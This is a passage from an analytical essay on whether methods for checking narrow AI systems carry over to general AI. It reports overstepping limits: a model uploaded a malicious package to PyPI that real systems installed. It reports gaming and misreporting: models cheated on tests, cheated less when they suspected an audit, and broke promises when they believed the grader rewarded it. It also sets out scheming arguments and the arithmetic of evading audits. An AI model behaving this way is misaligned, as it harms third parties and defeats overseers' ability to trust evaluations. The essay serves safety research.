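The rules of Go determined that KataGo had lost, so no judge had to be persuaded. Some of a general AI's work can be checked in the same way. If one AI writes a program and another finds an input that makes it crash, anyone can confirm the crash by running the program. A proof checker can confirm a counterexample to a mathematical claim. The AI looking for errors can then be far more capable than its overseers, because they don't have to follow its reasoning. Failing to find an error is still weaker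 evidence than finding one, as several rounds of patched KataGo networks showed. Debates over policy advice have no comparable test, so they work as a check only if the judge can recognise the decisive error when a debater points to it.

### Inspecting the mechanism

Steven Myers found errors in STRmix by repeating its calculations in a spreadsheet. The court disputes over source code concerned programs that people had written line by line, so a careful reader could at least hope to understand them. A language model's code is shorter, but reading it explains little about the model's behaviour, which depends on billions of numbers set during training. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do.

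Researchers can sometimes follow a model's steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead describes carrying the one, so inspection revealed an error in its explanation. But the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were much simpler than a research project.

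A less ambitious approach is to look for a single signal. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, fitted to be high for statements known to be true and low for those known to be false. If a model represents a claim internally as false but accepts it in its written answer, the probe may detect the mismatch. In November 2026 Gorbett and colleagues reported tests of such probes on 15 models. Both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time when the researchers used written answers, and 9.1% of the time when they used probes.

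The probes did better because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' written answers, so looking inside two models did not provide two independent checks. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find the false claims among those that both models had accepted. On familiar kinds of question, it ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a true one 82% of the time. On unfamiliar data, this fell to 64–66%, where guessing would give 50%.

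Probes have the same difficulty as test cases, because researchers fit them to questions whose answers they know and hope they measure the same thing on other questions. Burns and colleagues discuss one way this could fail. A model trained on human judgements might learn to predict what a person would say, which is nearly always true on easy questions but often isn't on questions beyond human ability. A probe fitted to the easy questions could track either the truth or the predicted human answer, and its score wouldn't show which.

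Some probes avoid labels by searching for a signal whose values for a statement and its opposite are consistent with each other. One of the Claude agents' methods combined such a probe with several other techniques and recovered 93% of the gap on small models. But Gorbett and colleagues cite evidence that unsupervised probes can settle on a prominent feature unrelated to truth.

Overseers can also inspect an AI's work rather than the AI itself. Wen and colleagues could still understand the methods their agents invented, and checking those methods took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to get harder if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest also training agents to produce work that people can follow. Understanding is useful for oversight only if it helps people find mistakes. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts learned to predict its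 moves, but not when to reject them.

Interpretability can give an overseer extra evidence about a model's answer, and sometimes show how the model reached it. Overseers can't yet use it to check a language model's whole calculation the way Myers checked STRmix's. The ratings below reflect the evidence so far. The motivated opponent has two entries because its rating depends heavily on who decides whether the opponent has found an error.

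| Way of checking | Version for general AI | Rating | Deciding condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases with known answers | Weak-to-strong generalisation | Carries over in part | Some of the known answers come from tasks like those the AI will do |
| Agreement between models | Panels of AI judges | Fails | Errors must be nearly independent, and leading models share many of theirs |
| Stated confidence | Calibrated probabilities | Carries over in part | Reliable outcomes keep arriving for the same kind of task |
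| Motivated opponent with a mechanical referee | Automated search for counterexamples | Carries over | A program can confirm the error |
| Motivated opponent with a weaker judge | Debate | Carries over in part | The judge can recognise an error once a debater points it out |
| Inspecting the mechanism | Interpretability | Carries over in part | The signal means the same thing on tasks where nobody knows the answer |

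## Honest mistakes versus strategic deception

All of those ratings assume that an AI behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking it. The five specialists met this assumption automatically. A hurricane model calculates the same track for a storm whether or not the National Hurricane Center will score it, so the scored forecasts are a fair sample of all its forecasts.

An error is non-strategic if its probability on a given task is the same whether or not anyone checks. It is strategic if the system makes it more often when nobody is checking, because an overseer would otherwise see it. The definition specifies the cause because a system may also behave differently in a test that is merely artificial or confusing. Such a test predicts behavior in real use poorly, even though the system is not deceiving anyone.

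The flaws in KataGo and in the mortgage ratings were non-strategic, although other people exploited them. KataGo misjudged rings of stones no matter who was watching, and in the ratings case the strategy came from the issuers who gamed the models. Anyone could have exposed these flaws by supplying the right position or bond, whereas a system that errs strategically may pass even when the auditor supplies exactly the right case.

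### What an audit would show

Suppose that an AI misbehaves on 5% of its tasks but holds back whenever it recognises an audit, and that it recognises 90% of audits. The audits will show misbehaviour on

5% × (1 − 0.90) = 0.5%

of tasks, a tenth of the true rate. More audits of the same kind would not help. After 100,000 of them, the auditors would know the figure of 0.5% to within about 0.05 percentage points, and it would still be wrong by a factor of ten. After only 300, there is a 22% chance that they would have seen no misbehaviour at all, and the rule of three would then tell them that the rate was below 1%. A system that misbehaved 5% of the time regardless of audits would have about one chance in five million of passing 300 of them.

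This example assumes that the AI never mistakes real work for an audit. If it sometimes does, it will hold back there too. Let m be the rate at which it misbehaves when it does not suspect an audit, r the share of audits it suspects, and f the share of real tasks it wrongly suspects. Then

rate in audits = m × (1 − r)

rate in real use = m × (1 − f).

With m at 5%, the results look like this:

| Audits suspected | Real tasks suspected | Misbehaviour in audits | Misbehaviour in real use |
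|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 0% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 50% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 96% | 96% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The audit misleads only to the extent that the AI suspects a test more often during tests (r) than during real use (f). If the AI suspects that nearly every task is a test, its audit record is accurate, because it behaves the same way in real use. But its good behaviour then depends on mistaking real tasks for tests, and might end if it got better at telling them apart.

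### Volkswagen's emissions software

Software can detect that it is being tested without being intelligent. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling nearly half a million diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test, in which a car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. According to the agency, the software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, and then ran the emission controls in full. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

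The engineers did the deceiving, since the software had no aims. But the same calculation applies to the regulators as to the auditors above, with r close to 100% and f close to zero. The regulators would have kept getting clean results even if they had repeated the laboratory test a thousand times.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. They drove three diesel cars around California with portable instruments on board, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. The researchers published their results in 2014, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before it admitted what the software did.

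Road measurements worked because the software recognised laboratory tests by their driving pattern and had no sensor that could detect an instrument in the boot, and because exhaust gas is easy to measure anywhere. A general AI might notice that it was being monitored, and some of its work has no comparable output to measure.

### Advisers who lie

A deceptive adviser can mislead someone who has carefully checked its record. Amateur experimenters began testing this with chess in 2023. *Deception chess*, LordWilmgaddark's post recruiting players, explains the rules. An inexperienced player faces a medium-strength engine and takes advice from three stronger players. Two are lying to make the player lose, and the player doesn't know which one is honest. The experiment is meant to resemble a person doing AI research with the help of an AI that may be malicious.

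*Deception Chess*, posted to the LessWrong forum that November, describes the first game. A player called Alex faced Komodo 12, a Chess.com engine. Someone outside the game assigned the advisers' roles at random and privately told them which roles they had.

If all three advisers had been honest, Alex could have followed the majority. Three advisers who each pick the better of two moves 80% of the time, and err independently, are right 90% of the time by majority vote. With two liars among the three, the liars can make the majority wrong whenever they choose.

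Tracking how often an adviser is right may not protect against deception. A chess game often depends on two or three positions, so an adviser who gives good advice on 38 moves out of 40 and lies about the other two can still make the player who trusts him lose. His record would nonetheless be better than that of an honest adviser who is right 80% of the time. A weather model with the same average accuracy as the deceptive adviser has no tendency to make its errors when they would do the most damage.

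The experiment is far too small to show how often people see through such advice. The players were mostly people who happened to be free at the same time, and in a second game the advisers had to explain chess notation to the player during the opening, so confusion could have hurt that player's results as much as deceit did. A player who won both of two games might have a true success rate as low as 22%, and one who lost both might have a rate as high as 78%.

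### Suspecting a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading language models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The technical report behind the findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of its runs on one test whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

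The 96% figure measures less than r in the formula above, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and reject the idea, or conclude that it is in a test and carry on as before. The figure also comes only from tests, so it gives no value for f. If Mythos 5.2 wondered about a test just as often during real work, its suspicions would not help it tell tests from real work.

Some evidence does connect a model's suspicion that it is being tested with its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a result from Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2. Investigators with access to the model's internal activity judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this awareness made the choices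 better or worse, or by how much. Without those estimates, nobody can correct the audit results for its effect.

The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect directly by giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. If the whole drop came from holding back, Fable 5.2 held back in about 79% of the cases where it would otherwise have cheated. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one obvious trap, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line might also have hinted at what the user wanted.

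*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with their decisions in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, whereas models trying to look good would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for improved its results if the stated purpose was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. At least part of the gap therefore seems to come from models misreading the test, which is not deception but still makes the test unrepresentative.

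Tests also still catch a lot of cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic took forbidden shortcuts in 7.8% to 14.1% of UK AISI's cybersecurity test runs. AISI regards these rates as lower limits because its monitor may have missed some cases. If the models suspected they were being tested, that did not stop them from cheating where the institute could detect it.

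### Siding with the grader

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning. A grader, usually another program, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This can produce a model that does what its developers want, or one that does whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. The two models behave identically as long as the grader gives high scores to what the developers want.

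*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to distinguish honest mistakes from strategic deception by changing what a model believes. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, while the other copy's described the reverse. Both copies then faced coding tasks in which finishing the work conflicted with keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers used training because a capable model that reads such information in a prompt may recognise a test and answer accordingly.

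They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its training:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended very heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, and this dependence had grown during training. These versions had no safety training, so the percentages are weak evidence about released models. But the comparison shows that ordinary training can make a model's good behaviour depend on the presence of a grader who wants it.

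A model like this may not have a long-term plan. Højmark and colleagues note that it might pursue the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, and their method can't distinguish between the two. Either way, a good score is weak evidence of how the model will act when there is no grader or when the grader can be fooled.

### Recklessness without concealment

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.

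Anthropic identified two faults. The models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a task. It found no attempt to conceal anything or evade oversight, and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

These were real situations that the models described as simulations, so f is evidently not zero. But the table above is based on the assumption that suspecting a test makes an AI behave better, and here the suspicion seems to have given the models an excuse to behave worse. It may have been only an excuse, because Mythos 5 mostly carried on when the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only once the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. This is a small sign that its answers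 depended on its audience, which is the defining feature of a strategic error, although Anthropic describes the model's answers to such questions as inconsistent.

Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious. The company had never tested models on an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It doesn't attribute the lack of warning to models hiding anything.

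AISI investigated a similar incident from its own tests of Mythos 5. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In Anthropic's replication of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or greater awareness of being tested. More tests of the same kind can't settle this, since both explanations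 predict the same results.

### The case for expecting scheming

Carlsmith, whose proposals for automating alignment research came up earlier, made the best-known case for taking planned deception seriously in a 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*. By scheming he means that a model performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training may give a capable model goals that extend beyond the task in front of it.
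2. If the model understands that it is in training, it can see that poor performance would lead developers to change it, while good performance would get it deployed with its goals intact.
3. This reasoning works for a very wide range of goals, so training could arrive at any of them and then reinforce it, because the model scores well.
4. Such a model would also behave well in tests of its motives, so developers might not find out.

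Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that a model capable enough to scheme would do so if developers trained it with ordinary methods. But he also argued that scheming may not be a good way to gain power, for instance if further training would change the model's goals anyway. He added that scheming requires extra reasoning, which may lower the model's performance, so training might remove it.

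The 2026 evidence supports parts of this argument. Models reason about tests, and Højmark and colleagues showed that training can increase a model's attention to its grader. None of these studies found a model protecting a long-term goal of its own. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research when given simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. In tests of newer models, UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage, but in 7% of cases Mythos Preview continued sabotage that was already under way.

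A defender of Carlsmith can reply that a schemer would pass these tests. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, makes the general point that a system capable of both deceiving and recognising evaluations could appear benign in them and act differently once deployed. This is correct, but a clean record is still evidence against a careless schemer. The AI in the first example, which misses one audit in ten, would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 1,000 audits without a lapse. If it missed only one in a thousand, the chance would be 95%. Clean records therefore become less reassuring as models get better at recognising tests.

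### The case for expecting incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, argue that the failures of very capable models will more often resemble industrial accidents than plots. They divide a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is error that recurs in the same direction, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. Suppose two models each get 30% of questions wrong. One gives the same wrong answers every time, so its errors are bias. The other gets different questions wrong on each attempt, so its errors are mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues define a model's incoherence as the share of its total error that comes from variance, and they expect a model that consistently pursues a wrong goal to show mostly bias.

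They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, generally repeating each question at least 30 times per model. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors were. In one model family, larger models made more coherent errors on easy questions but less coherent ones on the hardest, though the latter trend was rather noisy. In a toy experiment, larger models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

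One limit is that nearly all of these tasks had a clear right answer, and training had rewarded roughly the right thing. Hägele and colleagues worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve. The late version of o3 seems to be an example, because its promise-breaking followed its beliefs about the grader very closely.

Incoherence is also a share of the errors, and a small share of errors can cause most of the harm. Variance doesn't prove the absence of a plan either. If an AI misbehaves only on the few attempts in which it fails to notice an audit, an observer who can't see what it noticed will record occasional lapses that look random.

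The incidents at Anthropic don't fit either picture very well. The models pursued their tasks with great persistence for between 10 and 34 hours at a time, so their behavior was hardly incoherent. But they were pursuing the goal in their instructions, and they didn't hide what they were doing.

### What each view implies for the precedent

If most failures are incoherent, much of what people learned from overseeing narrow specialists also applies to general AI. Random errors are as common in audits as elsewhere, so a system's track record in audits is a fair guide to its reliability. Overseers can also run a task several times and combine the answers. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that averaging ten attempts cuts the variance to a tenth, but this doesn't work for irreversible actions, such as deleting a company's records.

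If an AI system schemes, its track record supports trust only in situations that it could not have told apart from the audited ones. The third premise of the argument from precedent, that general AI is relevantly similar to the specialists, would then fail for any check the system can recognise. Reward-seeking without a long-term plan would weaken the precedent nearly as much, because the specialists' records came from graded work, but the aim is to rely on general AI for work that nobody can grade.

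Auditors can restore some of the similarity by measuring real use, as the West Virginia researchers did. If they pick tasks at random after the AI has finished them, the audited tasks look like all the others while the AI is doing them, and r equals f. This method requires somebody who can tell afterwards whether the work was good. It also does little about rare opportunities for serious harm. If one task in 100,000 gives an AI such an opportunity, an audit of 1% of its tasks will include one only once in every ten million tasks, and by then the harm will have happened.

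## Breadth, persuasion and action in general AI

A general AI would be harder to oversee than a hurricane model even if it never deceived anyone. The National Hurricane Center can score a hurricane model's forecasts of a storm's track and wind speed, but no comparable score exists for a system that drafts contracts, plans experiments and answers medical questions.

### No single score

The evidence is mixed on whether a few tests are enough. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) suggests that they might be. It analysed the results of 156 language models on ten well-known benchmarks and found that a single factor, a kind of general ability, accounted for 75% of the variation. But *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tested 45 models on document-reading tasks, points the other way. The average correlation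 between scores on any two tasks was 0.66, but it fell to 0.09 after adjusting for each model's general ability.

The two results are compatible. Strong models beat weak ones at nearly everything, so a few tests will usually tell them apart. But someone overseeing a strong model already knows it is strong and needs to find where it is unexpectedly weak. Once overall strength is accounted for, a model's score on one task barely predicts its score on another, since a correlation of 0.09 explains less than 1% of the remaining variation.

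*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that a small change in phrasing or format can turn a right answer into a wrong one. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made their work worse on others that looked similar. Averages hide such gaps. A system that is right 99% of the time on twenty kinds of task and 60% of the time on one more has an average of 97%, but a person who uses it only for the last kind gets a wrong answer 40% of the time. Nobody has a list of all the kinds of task, and even for 1,000 known kinds, showing that the error rate is below 1% on each would take 300 checks per kind without an error, by the rule of three, or 300,000 in total.

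Some specialists had a mild version of this problem. The European Centre's AI model was good at predicting hurricane tracks and terrible at predicting wind speed, which forecasters discovered by scoring the two separately. The sepsis warning system that failed in American hospitals had looked accurate in its developer's tests. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in those tests it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made. Outside researchers discovered the failure by testing it again in hospitals. Testing each use separately is manageable when a system has one or two uses. A general AI has many more, so its overseers would have to either do a great deal of testing or restrict the system to tasks that someone has tested.

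### A system that argues for its answers

Unlike a chess engine, which only returns a move, a language model can persuade people who doubt its answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) measured how persuasive language models are in four experiments with nearly 7,000 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

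The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Then 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with the AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence, while a conversation with a professional canvasser raised them by 7 pence.

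Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Persuasion followed the total number of claims more closely than the number of accurate ones. Listeners could hardly tell when claims were false, since the share of a partner's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had made things up.

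Suppose an overseer relies on an AI's explanations to judge its answers. The AI is right 90% of the time, and its explanations convince her 80% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. Of the answers she approves, 90% will be right, the same share as if she had approved everything. Her approval is useful only if explanations of wrong answers convince her less often than explanations of right ones.

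Real overseers may be harder to persuade than these participants, who were online volunteers discussing policy questions, many of which have no correct answer, with an AI that had instructions to persuade them. An expert in her own field should do better, and the AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0). The effect also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But that fading would not help an overseer who approves a plan ten minutes after reading the case for it.

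Overseers could limit how much an AI writes and how quickly. The experiment suggests that these limits would help, though they only brought the AI down to the level of coached champions.

The DNA software is the nearest parallel among the specialists, because people argued for it. Mark Perlin testified in support of the program his own company sold, and the courts dealt with this by letting the defence cross-examine him and call its own experts. Debate between AI models is meant to provide the same protection.

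### Acting before anyone keeps score

A forecast does nothing until somebody acts on it. An AI agent sends the email or deletes the files itself, so a mistake can do its damage before anyone has scored it. The number of decisions still waiting for a score is roughly

decisions per day × days until the outcome is known.

Five-day hurricane forecasts are issued every six hours, so forecasters issue 4 × 5 = 20 of them before they can check the first. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, with results that take a month to appear, takes 30,000 actions before the first result appears. If the agent errs once in 1,000 actions, it will have made about 30 errors before anyone can detect the first.

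Trading programs already act without waiting for approval. They may have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices move too far. A circuit breaker works only if there is a signal that everyone can see at once, such as a share price, and if stopping is fairly harmless.

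Narayanan and Kapoor recommend circuit breakers for AI too, along with "least privilege" (giving a system access only to what its task requires) and designing actions so that people can reverse them. If only 1% of the agent's 1,000 daily actions are hard to undo, a person has to approve ten a day instead of all of them, but somebody first has to work out which ten. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package to PyPI, the upload was reversible in that the repository could delete the package, but deleting it would not have undone the installations on 15 real systems.

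### Records that start again

Go players had used KataGo for about three years before anyone found its weakness. General models tend to be replaced sooner. Hackenburg and colleagues ran their experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 with models including Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4. By the end of 2026, testers were examining Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2.

Showing that an error rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error. At ten scored cases a day, that is 300 days, and the developer may well have released a successor by then. If a research project takes two years to prove right or wrong, the model could be retired before any result is available.

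Some of the old model's track record will still apply if the new model resembles it, but consecutive versions can differ in important ways. For example, Fable 5.2 cheated far less when told that its task was a test, while being told this hardly changed how much Fable 5.1 cheated.

Specialists change too, and the usual check is to run the new version on old cases. The European Centre's developers tested their 2026 correction on the storms of 2025, and a DNA laboratory can run its stored mixtures through an updated program in days. Developers of general AI can do some of this by keeping a private set of tasks with known answers, as long as the answers stay out of the training data. But they can't rerun an agent's past work with other people, because those people would have responded differently if the agent had acted differently.

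### Models that help build their successors

General AI increasingly helps to develop and test its successors. OpenAI described this process in September (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). At the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the acceleration was creating new dangers, and called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

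If one model writes the tests and monitoring software for the next, both sets of tools may have that model's blind spots. Suppose each generation's checks have a 10% chance of missing a certain fault. If the checks are independent, the fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving three generations, but if every set of checks inherits the same blind spot, the chance stays at 10% no matter how many generations there are.

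Two of the specialists had this problem, KataGo because it trained against itself and the mortgage CDO ratings because they were built on earlier ratings. The useful checks started from evidence the systems had not produced, which was games against an outside opponent for KataGo and the underlying loans for the ratings. People can still check much AI research this way by rerunning the experiments with tools the model did not write, but they lose some of the speed that made automation attractive.

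In a post about a chart of automation at Anthropic, Narayanan argues that handing every well-defined task to AI would still leave people with the hard-to-specify work in between. He welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people enough points of contact to stay in control. He thinks control could break down in a fully closed loop, where AI improves AI with no such points, and he would rather regulate that loop than the amount of computing power a developer uses.

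### Narayanan and Kapoor on familiar controls

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of something close to the argument from precedent. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish an AI's capability from its power. They argue that a very capable AI can do little harm if people restrict what it can reach, and that fields such as cybersecurity and system safety have long experience with such restrictions. In their reply to critics, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They conclude that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

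That conclusion depends on the outside limits holding, and in particular on people noticing when to tighten them. Self-driving cars are an encouraging example. The essay describes Waymo as both the cautious company and the market leader, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. But the essay also discusses social media, where regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Some of general AI's failures will be obvious and have an identifiable cause, as car crashes do, but others will be hard to trace, like the harms of social media, and the familiar controls have a poor record with that kind.

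The persuasion results also weaken their case. They said control would be especially tractable if concerns about superhuman persuasion proved unfounded, and predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Persuading people to make small donations to charity doesn't refute that prediction, because people often donate willingly. But they had also argued that humans' slowness doesn't matter for most tasks, and in these experiments the AI's lead came from its speed.

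*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critique, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too much from gradual change. It argues that a technology whose effects arrive slowly at first may still turn out unlike earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept a version of this. In a footnote to their reply, they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of that sort. Several AI companies are trying to bring one about.

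### Drexler on bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, would preserve the precedent by keeping AI divided into specialists. In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he describes AI systems as services, each doing something that somebody wants with bounded time and resources. He argues in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute that such services could eventually cover almost everything, including the development of new services. A city that wanted a bridge might use one service to design it, another to test the design and a third to plan the construction, with people making the decisions in between. Each service would have one job, so its users could score it much as they score a weather model.

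The proposal assumes that people can get nearly everything they want from AI in this form. If a single agent that handles the whole project is cheaper or faster, somebody will build one. Narayanan and Kapoor call working "end-to-end" in this way an "ever-present temptation", although they expect the risks to discourage it. In a later article, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler writes that dangerous agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". His plan therefore depends on people already having superintelligent services to help them detect and contain a rogue agent. Drexler hopes they will have them by then, according to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of the report.

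It also has a weakness that would remain even if nobody built an agent. Services that each pass their own test can fail in combination, as the two stages of mortgage rating did. The risk is greater if the service that designs the bridge and the one that tests the design run on the same language model, because they would share many faults while appearing to be separate specialists.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on the untestable step

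Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the precedent altogether. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). Their case against relying on experience is in an online supplement, which a reader reproduced in the comments on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*.

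The supplement divides history into Before and After. Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, so developers can test it and survive their mistakes. After, it could do both, and whatever made it safe has to keep working. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing a colleague's fitness to be dictator of a country by making him the pretend dictator of a town, where the residents can still throw him out. Part of the worry is that an AI might behave strategically, but the problem would remain even if it didn't. An AI may change a lot as it becomes superintelligent, and any prediction of how it will change relies on a theory that nobody has been able to test under the conditions of After.

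The argument assumes that After differs from Before in some way that matters for safety and that earlier tests can't reveal. One commenter replies that a new situation need not differ in the ways that matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wrote the non-review, says that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a single threshold beyond which it is too late to recover. In the comments he extends the story of the colleague to many generations, who will start as interns and work their way up to running a town and then a province, with real responsibilities at every stage. Barak thinks that any tendency to pursue the wrong goals would cause visible and growing failures long before the last promotion, so if things end badly, it will be because people wasted many chances to learn.

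This is a good reply to the idea of a sudden, silent change, and the break-ins during cybersecurity exercises are the sort of early failure that Barak expects. It shows less convincingly that the lessons from such failures will be sufficient. KataGo's developer could study every defeat, yet researchers who retrained their attack kept beating the improved versions. Another commenter points out that even much better monitoring gets its final test only when an AI actually can take over, and that nobody can repeat the test if the monitoring fails.

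*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that AI might take over but finds no support for Yudkowsky's estimate that the probability is above 98%. Doubting that estimate is not nearly enough to support the argument from precedent, which requires a positive reason to expect that methods developed on weaker systems will keep working. Even a 10% chance that they won't is a lot when the mistake would be permanent.

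In the same comments, one reader wanted developers to get failures close to zero on tasks that current models can already handle before building stronger models. Another was wary of this target because researchers who adopt it will tend to see any drop in the failure rate as progress.
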